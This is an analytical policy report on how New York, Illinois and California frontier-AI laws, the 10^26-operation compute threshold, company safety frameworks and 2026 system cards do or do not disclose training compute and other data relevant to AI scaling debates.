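- the company's name and every other name under which it does business;
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York;
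- its large owners, which for a private company means everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, now or in the past five years, and for a publicly traded company only those with 50 percent or more;
- three people whom officials can contact.

None of this corresponds to any of the six items. The statement concerns the company, and the statute does not require it to name any models, so developers with one frontier model and with twelve could file the same form. Developers must renew it every two years, or earlier if its contents change materially or a frontier model changes hands. Training a model with ten times the compute of the last one would not, by itself, require an update. The names of owners might help someone guess which cloud company supplies a developer's compute, but they don't show how much compute a training run used.

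The office must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed. The list adds nothing about developers that already sell frontier models, but it could occasionally reveal a new one. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so a company with enough revenue would have to file before it had released anything. Its name on the list might be the first public sign of the run. The list could give this sign only once for each company, and it would not show how far past the threshold the run went or whether it succeeded.

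The Department of Financial Services' new office, Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers have until 1 January to register. Two days after the launch, Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reported that the portal required a login and that neither the law nor the state's announcement listed the companies that had registered.

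The form is also behind the login. The act lets DIGIT prescribe the form and require information beyond the items listed in the statute, and it gives DIGIT wider authority to make rules. DIGIT could therefore already be asking about training compute, but nothing public indicates that it is. The act keeps the contact details in each statement off the published list, but it does not settle whether addresses and owners will appear beside the companies' names.

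DIGIT can penalize a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or failing to correct false information. A full year without filing would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The attorney general's larger penalties may also apply.

New York is still hiring the staff who will check what companies send. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The hire, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act and other AI safety laws, which was also still hiring, according to EconoTimes. A compliance lawyer is a sensible first choice for an office whose first task is to make sure companies file.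 Checking a claim about training compute would take different skills, because someone would have to compare the developer's records with the machines it used and how long they ran.

New York may soon go further. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal that would give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, and potentially limit the computing resources that AI companies use. The limit is the most relevant to scaling data, because the state would probably need regular computing figures from each developer to enforce it, although it could keep those figures confidential.

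### Illinois and the independent audit

Illinois has already adopted an audit requirement in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Most of the act follows the California and New York laws, and the Illinois General Assembly's bill text defines catastrophic risk by the same thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must adopt a framework, publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and file disclosure statements, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. They must also hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which the California and New York laws do not require.

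Illinois's disclosure duty starts on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The same analysis argues that the three states' laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer their models in all three states. If that is right, Illinois's audits will test much the same documents that companies publish for California and New York.

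Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification. The scaling dispute lacks verification, which is one of the six items, but the audit covers only the developer's compliance. The transparency duties that Illinois shares with the other states concern risk management, so an auditor could find that a company had fully followed its framework without assessing whether its published loss curve was accurate.

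BillTrack50's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315*, mentions provisions on access and reporting in connection with the audits but doesn't specify which records an auditor may see, so it's unclear whether they include training records. An auditor would probably need some access to compute figures. To check that a developer has published a report on every model the law covers, the auditor has to know which models are covered, which presumably means looking at how the developer counted its training operations. But the auditor might need to confirm only that a model was above or below the threshold.

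The developer's commitments will largely determine how much more the auditor needs. If its framework requires new tests after every fourfold increase in training compute, the auditor can't judge compliance without knowing the compute of successive runs. If the framework requires new tests every six months, the auditor needs only the test dates. Held-out loss would matter only if the company used it to decide when a model needed testing. This gives developers who want to keep their training figures from auditors a slightly perverse incentive to write frameworks that don't refer to those figures.

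The audit may reveal more about unreleased models. The framework must cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models, so an auditor checking that part needs to know which models the company uses internally and what its tests found. Those models could include one like GPT-6.1 Astra. But the auditor can report that the company followed its procedures for internal models without naming them, counting them or describing how they turned out.

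## The threshold of 10^26 operations as a data point

If California's or New York's law covers a model, training it took more than 10^26 operations. This is a lower bound on compute per run, and neither law gives the public a more precise figure.

A developer can reach the threshold in many ways. Suppose a model has 500 billion active parameters, meaning the ones that take part in processing a given token (many large models leave most of their parameters idle at each step). If the developer trains it on about 33 trillion tokens, the rule C ≈ 6ND gives

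6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26

Training a model with a trillion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about the same total number of operations, and the fact that a developer is covered doesn't show which of the two models it built.

### What the lower bound leaves open

The laws set no upper threshold. If a company deploys one model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and another trained with 5 × 10^27, it must publish the same types of information about both, even though the second used about 45 times as much compute.

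How different should their losses be? In the 2020 fit by Kaplan and colleagues, loss is proportional to C^-0.050, so 45 times the compute multiplies loss by about 0.83, a cut of 17 percent. The later formula, which includes the loss that no amount of training removes, gives a much smaller figure. With the constants as Besiroglu and colleagues refitted them, it is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

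If each developer splits its compute optimally between parameters and training tokens, the smaller run ends at a loss of about 1.879 and the larger at about 1.848. The reducible part of the loss halves, from 0.062 to 0.031, but the total loss falls by less than 2 percent.

At the pace that Cotra and Denain measured in OpenAI's models between 2022 and early 2026, a difference of 0.03 in loss equals about 16 months of progress. At the pace since February, it equals about ten weeks. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI measured its loss on its own code and the formula describes general text. Both formulas also come from runs with less than a hundredth of the threshold's compute, so either could be badly wrong at this scale. Researchers could test the formulas well with the measured losses and compute of two such models, but not by knowing only that the law covers both.

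The legal count also adds reinforcement learning to pretraining, although pretraining loss, as Kaplan stresses, does not depend on reinforcement learning. Suppose the developer of the larger model spent 4.9 × 10^27 operations on reinforcement learning and only 10^26 on pretraining. If all of the smaller model's compute went into pretraining, the formula would predict a slightly higher loss for the larger model. Even an exact total would therefore be hard to use without the split between the two stages.

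Outsiders may not know that a model is covered, because neither law's list of required facts includes a statement that the model is legally a "frontier model". A published system card doesn't prove that a model is covered, since companies also publish system cards for models below the threshold.

### Which models are above the threshold

Published accounts disagree on how many models the law covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model meets the threshold and places it "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. But the Carnegie Endowment (October 2025) reported that outside analysts put a few models above it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to cross it soon.

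Brookings is almost certainly wrong that the threshold is orders of magnitude above the largest training runs. If it were even two orders of magnitude above them, those runs would have used at most 10^24 operations, less than twice what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022. Brookings also says the law already covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The law covers a company only if it has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold, so both claims could be true only if each of those companies had started a run far larger than any it had finished.

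The Carnegie figure was reasonable for its date, but it consisted of outsiders' estimates, which Anthropic has since given a reason to distrust. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and co-author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, said that people outside the company generally overestimate the compute behind its Claude models. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), he said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, some much less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier of capability. He later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

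Neither state's law makes a company publish this much about compute, and it bears on the scaling dispute. If some of the most capable models of 2026 needed less than 10^26 operations, bigger runs can't be the only source of recent progress. McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of it. Outsiders can't check his figure, and a company has an interest in appearing efficient. But he used the figure to argue for a lower threshold that would bring more of Anthropic's models under regulation, and he acknowledged that disclosing it hurt Anthropic competitively.

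McCandlish's statement doesn't name the models on either side of the threshold, though "most" suggests that at least one Claude model is above it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the larger Mythos and Fable models exceed 10^26 and that several of the Opus models fall below it. Any count of covered models for late 2026 would also have to rely on such guesses, since most developers keep their training compute secret. In October 2025, the analysts put the number at "a few". It has probably grown since then, but the public record doesn't support a precise count.

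### What goes into the count

California's definition, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". It requires the count to include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

The count is therefore cumulative. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7.5 × 10^25 operations and then releases three updates, each adding 10^25 operations to the previous version. The first two updates stay below the threshold, at 8.5 and 9.5 × 10^25. The third reaches 1.05 × 10^26 and becomes a frontier model, even though it added only 10^25 operations. A researcher who added up the totals for all three updates would count the base run three times.

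Developers also use compute for much else when building a model, and the definition doesn't settle whether to count it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that developers count all the compute used on a project, including what they use to prepare data, to train other models that the final one learns from, and to train versions they discard. It criticises the narrower guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches and recomputation. The table applies the two approaches to an invented project.

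| Activity | Operations (× 10^25) | Running total (× 10^25) | In California's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the released model | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training text | 1 | 9 | Unclear |
| Abandoned runs and rejected versions | 3 | 12 | Unclear |
| Training a larger model to learn from | 15 | 27 | Probably not |

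The narrow method gives 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold, so the law doesn't cover the model. Counting the whole project gives 2.7 × 10^26 operations, more than three times as many and well over the threshold.

Synthetic text, which one model writes for another to learn from, takes a lot of compute to produce because each token requires about two operations per active parameter. A model with 500 billion active parameters that writes 10 trillion tokens uses about 10^25 operations. These operations helped to produce the final model, but it is debatable whether they were "used to train" it.

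Abandoned runs are even harder to handle. If a developer trains five versions and keeps the best, Casper and colleagues would count all five, because choosing among them helped produce the final model. This makes sense for measuring a company's effort. For a scaling curve, though, researchers would want each run listed separately, because training the four rejected versions did not update the fifth's parameters.

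The largest item in the table is the "teacher", the larger model that a smaller "student" learns from in knowledge distillation. Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as a real case. Its developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, but that figure excluded the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned. In the invented project, the teacher used 1.5 × 10^26 operations and is itself a frontier model. If the developer keeps the teacher in-house and deploys only the student, it owes no transparency report for either under the narrow count. Curl (2025) warns of this loophole in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* and suggests the state may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's.

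A similar problem arises when a developer fine-tunes an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public. Curl reads the act as counting the original developer's pretraining compute toward the fine-tuner's total. Curl notes that the fine-tuner may not be able to calculate that total, since Alibaba, for example, did not disclose the compute used to train its open-weight Qwen models. A company such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively, might also become a frontier developer, in Curl's view, by adapting a large enough model for customer service. But leaving out the original compute would exempt companies that deploy models near the frontier after modest training of their own.

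The act's definition of a frontier developer may not cover Airbnb, because it applies to a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power, which seems to mean that person's own use. Curl would count all the compute but limit the duties to companies with a substantial business in developing AI. Casper and colleagues would exclude the compute behind openly available models that a developer gets for free from others, partly because reliable figures for it are often impossible to find. They would still count a model that the same developer had released within, say, the previous six months, so that a company could not publish a half-finished model and then leave it out of the count.

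Even for a single training run, the total depends on which operations one counts. To save memory, a developer may discard intermediate results as the model processes text and recalculate them when working backwards. Repeating the whole forward calculation raises the total from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The model with 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens would then need about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, with no additional learning. The Frontier Model Forum would exclude the repeated calculations, while Casper and colleagues would include every operation the developer actually performs.

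The number of operations a cluster can perform also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. A chip can work faster if it stores each number in fewer bits. BF16, a common format, uses 16 bits per number, and FP8 uses 8. According to Nesov, FP8 usually doubles a chip's speed, but makes Nvidia's new Rubin chips 4.4 times as fast. Suppose a cluster of Rubin chips can perform 3 × 10^25 operations in a month in BF16. In FP8, it could perform about 1.3 × 10^26. The law counts operations in both formats equally, so only the FP8 run would cross the threshold, even though both runs used the same hardware for the same time.

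An outsider who estimates training compute from the hardware can easily put a model on the wrong side of the threshold by getting the number format wrong. Nesov himself had assumed that Anthropic used FP8 when he estimated that the initial training of its Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After McCandlish's statement he revised several assumptions, and he now thinks that the company used BF16, that the models have about 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion, and that training took about half as much hardware as he had thought.

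All this weakens the lower bound. If one developer counts its whole project and another counts only the final model's training, "more than 10^26" means something different for each, and 6ND for the first developer's model could be well below the threshold. Casper and colleagues propose that developers produce an itemised report explaining each estimate and exemption. A researcher could then discard the items that don't belong on a scaling curve and add up the rest. SB 53 doesn't require such a report, and neither does New York's RAISE Act, which no longer has its separate test based on the cost of compute.

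### The federal order behind the number

California took the number from President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, as a footnote in the Brookings article mentions. The order used it as a stopgap until the Commerce Department defined which models should fall under new reporting duties. SB 53 did not copy the order's lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

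The order required Commerce to make developers of models above the threshold report to the federal government on a continuing basis. Developers would have reported their current and planned training, including how they protected it from interference; who owned and held the model weights, and how the weights were secured; and the results of safety tests in which experts tried to make the model do harm. The order did not specifically require them to report loss or the exact compute of each run. But officials would have known about planned runs, which California's transparency reports do not cover.

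Companies would also have had to report the location and computing power of any cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that speed would take 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full capacity. In practice it would take several weeks, because clusters run well below their theoretical maximum. An official who knew a cluster's capacity and how long a run had lasted could have calculated the maximum compute the run could have used. With the legal threshold as the minimum, this would have given the government, but no one outside it, a range for each large run.

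President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. California and New York adopted its threshold but not its requirement to report planned training and computing clusters.

### California's review of the definitions

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to reconsider the threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the department must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department can't change the definitions itself. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but late amendments replaced that power with the department's recommendations.

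*California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, presents the yearly review of the definition as a guard against "scope creep", since cheaper computing and continued investment could push more models over a fixed threshold. The Carnegie Endowment warned of the opposite problem, that more efficient methods would produce capable and risky models below the threshold. It noted that DeepSeek's models fell below it, even though US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models.

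McCandlish's statement suggests that the second problem has already arrived. He said that a threshold of 10^26 could miss some highly capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the incident at Hugging Face outside the regulation's scope. IT之家 reports that since June Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, the level the EU's AI Act already uses. The model with 500 billion active parameters would reach that level after training on only 3.3 trillion tokens. A lower threshold would cover more models, but outsiders could infer even less about a model's compute from the fact that it was covered. If the state kept both thresholds and required companies to report which one a model had passed, outsiders would at least know whether its compute was between 10^25 and 10^26 or above 10^26.

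The act requires the department to consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, take advice from academics, companies, the open-source community and governments, and favour definitions that are simple to apply. The department should also aim for developers to be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, and for others to be able to verify this.

Outside verification is the aim most relevant to the scaling dispute, and the present definition meets it poorly. Casper and colleagues quote an earlier argument by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler that outsiders can verify compute. That may be true when an auditor has access to a company's records, or when the developer of an open-weight model has published the number of training tokens. For most leading models, the public has neither. If the Opus 4 models are among those McCandlish meant, Nesov's estimate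 for them was at least three times too high.

A threshold based on capability would be easier to verify in one respect, because outsiders can test a released model themselves. But it would give poor early notice, because a developer can't be sure of a model's scores before training it. A compute threshold gives better early notice, since developers have to budget for compute in advance, but it is harder for outsiders to verify. The department could serve both aims by keeping a compute threshold and recommending that developers publish the figures behind their count. Parameters, tokens and reinforcement learning compute would account for much of that count and also supply two of the six items.

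The department has not yet made public whether it is considering this. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments on each of the three definitions until 1 June 2026 and reserved the right to publish the comments with commenters' names. As of May, the page contained no draft or findings. The state's register of agency reports still showed no filing in August (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) listed which companies the policy should cover among the design choices that California makes at the start of implementation.

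A separate state report, which Governor Newsom released on 18 November, may supersede the review. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the report recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. If the legislature adopted standards for every developer, the threshold would matter less in determining who has to follow the rules. Testing during training would also give testers a reason to find out how far a run had progressed, which they could express in operations.

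## The published frontier AI frameworks

Until February 2026, Anthropic used a measure based on training compute to decide when a model needed new safety tests. SB 53 allows such measures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now rely mainly on what a model can do, and none of their testing rules specifies an amount of compute.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected all public versions of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks as of September 2026. The table lists the latest versions from eight large American companies in that collection.

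| Company | Framework | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | 2 (24 July 2026) |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 (15 April 2025) |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2 (7 April 2026) |
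| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | February 2025 |

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two documents because they separate what the law requires from their own voluntary policies. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also meant to meet SB 53, and it summarises how the company follows the EU's code of practice. The older, voluntary policies remain in force, and OpenAI (2026) still calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

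### Effective compute and the fourfold rule

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. Better algorithms let a developer train a better model with the same number of operations, so counting operations alone understates how far the model has advanced. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, used effective compute for this reason. It defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as a new pretrained model doing as well on the relevant tasks as the baseline model would have with K times its training compute.

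Suppose a company used 10^25 operations to train its baseline model. It then trains a new model with better methods and 2 × 10^25 operations, and the new model performs as well as one trained with the old methods and 5 × 10^25 operations would have. Effective compute has grown fivefold, with a factor of 2 from the increase in actual compute and a factor of 2.5 from better methods.

Anthropic promised to assess a model thoroughly for dangerous capabilities once effective compute had grown at least fourfold since the last such assessment. The model in the example would have needed this assessment, even though its actual compute had only doubled.

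To apply this rule, Anthropic needed something close to the data missing from the scaling dispute. It had to know the compute behind the baseline model, how performance rose with compute under the old methods, and how the new model scored on the same tests. With these figures, the company could also have separated the contribution of compute from that of better methods, which outsiders estimate at anywhere from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The policy included none of these figures, only the number four. Anthropic planned to track the measure during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, though it called the method an open research question.

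Under the formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, a fourfold increase in compute from 10^26 operations lowers total loss by only about 0.7 percent, so a small error in the fitted curve could move a model from one side of the trigger to the other. Outsiders had no way to check which curve Anthropic used.

Outsiders also could not infer from a new assessment that effective compute had grown fourfold. Anthropic had to reassess a model after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements too, and the executive responsible for the policy could order an assessment at any time. The six-month limit may well have mattered more than the fourfold trigger. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes between seven and eight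 months. Effective compute would have to grow more than sixteenfold a year to reach the fourfold trigger before the six-month limit.

A second rule would have required Anthropic to measure effective compute during training. If an existing model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company promised to pause training any other model that had reached at least the same effective compute. Announcing such a pause publicly would have given outsiders a rare comparison between an unfinished model and a finished one, but the policy didn't commit Anthropic to an announcement, only to preparing people inside the company for a pause.

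Other developers had similar rules. Google reportedly used a sixfold multiple in 2024. According to Zhu, the Korean internet company Naver aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. In July 2026 Naver replaced this rule with assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards, based on a system's context, use and impact.

Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report, a combined assessment of its models and safeguards, every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but it does not quantify "significantly". Outsiders can check the new schedule more easily because they can see whether a report came out on time, but the schedule does not show how quickly training runs are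 growing.

The rewrite also loosened Anthropic's promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better, on balance, than keeping commitments a company won't follow, but warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The argument also has some force for the fourfold rule, since effective compute was hard to define. But Anthropic could have published estimates of it without promising to act on them.

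### What the current frameworks do with compute

OpenAI's framework uses training compute only to help determine which models it covers, through the legal thresholds of 10^26 operations in California and 10^25 in the EU. The company then sorts models by capability, with three tiers each for hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. A model in the top hacking tier might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed, but the framework doesn't require them after any particular increase in compute.

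Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses model size, which is closely related to compute, to help decide whether a later version of a model needs a new assessment. Google assesses each new frontier model before its first release outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it first checks whether the model has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, based on the model's size, its origins, the types of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. Google therefore has size and capability figures for successive versions of its models, two of the six items, but the framework doesn't specify how large an increase in either would require a new assessment.

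Google also uses the check to decide whether a new version is "substantially modified", the term SB 53 uses for updates that need their own transparency report. A version counts only if its capabilities have grown materially and this could undermine Google's earlier case that the risk was acceptable. If Google spent heavily on further training and the model barely improved, the new version would not count. That is sensible for safety, but it leaves out the updates that a sceptic of scaling would most want to hear about. OpenAI similarly sees no need to update its report on a model whose capabilities have not materially changed.

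Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, mentions effective scaling in a footnote about the pace of progress. A model reaches the policy's threshold for automating AI research if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold reached if AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate and automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. The footnote illustrates this doubling with a normal year in which compute and efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. A year at double the pace must bring two normal years' progress, which means effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

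To judge this, Anthropic has to estimate how fast capabilities would have improved without AI's help, and how much of any acceleration came from added compute or staff. Outsiders would learn at most whether the company thought the threshold had been crossed, which would tell them little about returns on compute. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not reached if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows. If returns on compute fell and AI-assisted research exactly offset the decline, Anthropic would report the threshold as not reached, just as it would if nothing had changed.

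Outside reviewers can't fill this gap. Anthropic requires an external review of a Risk Report only in certain cases, such as when the report covers a model past this threshold and has significant redactions. The reviewers then see an almost complete version but may not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

Meta and xAI also seem to rely on judgements of risk. According to Zhu, Meta's framework used to rule out releasing a high-risk model, but now allows it if safeguards reduce the risk enough. Until June 2026, xAI's framework allowed deployment only if a model was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. xAI replaced this numerical criterion with a general assessment of whether each risk is acceptable. The passages Zhu quotes from the two frameworks don't mention training compute.

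### Changes between versions

A researcher might still try to use the frameworks as a data series, for example by recording when each company's models crossed each threshold. This works only if the thresholds stay the same or the researcher knows when they changed. *Silent Revision* measured how often companies disclose such changes.

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers and traced 710 commitments, which are statements about what the company does, will do or may do. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who acts, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

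Companies had published such an account for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. The accounts properly identified 140 of these changes, or 36 percent. For another 134, they mentioned the commitment or the general area without explaining the change, and for the remaining 118 they mentioned neither. Zhu's headline rate of 64 percent combines the last two groups. The other four pairs were from xAI, which published no account of any revision.

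Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to identify 70 percent of these changes properly, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The difference comes almost entirely from vague announcements rather than silence, since companies did not mention 33 percent of the weakened commitments and 30 percent of the strengthened ones.

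The headline rate is more reliable than the breakdown. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent repeats, and Zhu, who had written the rules and formed the hypothesis, settled the disagreements. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the headline rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent, but the share of changes that companies had not mentioned at all fell from 53 to 30 percent. The headline rate is 49 percent if one counts whole sections instead of single commitments.

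Anthropic's announcement of the rewrite described the new reporting schedule but didn't mention that the rewrite removed the fourfold compute trigger. Someone who followed only the announcements could have kept treating each assessment as a possible sign of a fourfold increase. Google's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research also became less precise, although Google announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. The threshold used to describe progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020 to 2024 rates, and now compares progress with unspecified "historical rates".

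Anthropic's SB 53 compliance framework is no easier to use as a time series. According to its changelog, the company revised the tier for automated AI research in March, June and July 2026, so a model below that tier in February and one below it in August were measured against different standards. Zhu found that Anthropic had also removed the three earlier versions from its website, so outsiders can't compare the texts. Meta once replaced its framework file without changing the version number, and the new text no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones.

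SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes, but they can explain why they made a revision without listing what changed. In the three pairs completed before the law took effect, companies failed to properly identify 60 percent of changes, compared with 67 percent in the five completed since. Eight pairs are too few to show that the law made any difference. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies for most of its revisions, though not for the large one in February.

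Until companies do this consistently, a researcher has to save dated copies of each framework and compare the full texts. This would produce a reliable history of the companies' rules, which would help interpret a series of test results but would not supply the missing figures on compute.

### Accusations and admitted lapses

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI in early 2026 of breaking its own framework, which OpenAI denied. The accusation concerned safeguards for a new coding model, not the compute or data used to train it. The current frameworks contain few promises about training inputs that a company could be accused of breaking.

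Anthropic's first policy did contain such a promise, which the company admitted it had not fully kept. According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), a review in October 2024 found several lapses. The company had finished one set of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The lapse most relevant to scaling involved the policy's sixfold safety buffer, which was meant to ensure that tests gave warning well before further scaling produced a dangerous model. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that buffer.

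Anthropic explained that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Even with access to its own compute, data and test results, it could not confidently predict how a sixfold increase would affect a particular dangerous ability. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss from far smaller runs, but loss is an average over a whole text and is easier to predict than any single skill. Anthropic reported that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time, which is mild evidence for the believers in scaling, but it published no curve to support this.

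## The transparency reports published in 2026

A framework sets out a company's rules, so figures about a particular model would have to come from the report the company releases with that model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 system cards contain many test results, and Anthropic also uses its cards to analyse how fast its models are improving. Neither company's cards give the compute, size or pretraining loss of its latest models.

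### What the cards reveal about training

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, at first only for customers in its Daybreak programme, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). SB 53 counts a release to selected customers as deployment, and OpenAI published the model's system card the same day. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has three short paragraphs. OpenAI writes that it used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information, and that it uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason before they answer. It adds that scores for its older models may differ from those published at launch. The section has no figures for compute, parameters, tokens or loss, and it omits the hardware, the training dates and the share of reinforcement learning.

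Other parts of the card contain some information about Astra's training, but little that helps estimate how large the run was. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour partly to the composition of its pretraining data, so Astra is probably more than an older base model with extra reinforcement learning. One hacking test uses only software flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff, so Astra's training text must end by about the beginning of June.

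The table applies the six items to this card and to Anthropic's latest one, with section numbers in brackets.

| System card | Compute per run | Model and data size | Held-out loss | Comparable capability scores | Run outcomes | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Absent (2) | Absent (2) | Absent (2) | Partly disclosed (10.1) | Partly disclosed (3) | Partly disclosed (5.2, 10.1) |
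| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Absent (1) | Absent (1) | Absent (1) | Partly disclosed (2.2, 2.3) | Partly disclosed: the model came out | Partly disclosed (2.3.6, 6.5.7) |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, finds no meaningful difference between the training section of Anthropic's November card and those of its earlier cards. None of them states training compute or model size, so McCandlish's remark in December about Claude models below 10^26 operations was news. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share a card because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so they count as one training run.

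Every card for a released model shows at least that the run produced something worth releasing. OpenAI also says that it paused workloads that did not meet its new safeguards, but it doesn't say how many or how large they were. The companies' claims about capability are slightly more informative. In June 2026 Anthropic called Mythos 5 "the most capable model we have ever trained", so it had no better model unreleased. OpenAI called Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", so it may have had a better one in-house. No law requires companies to use the more informative wording.

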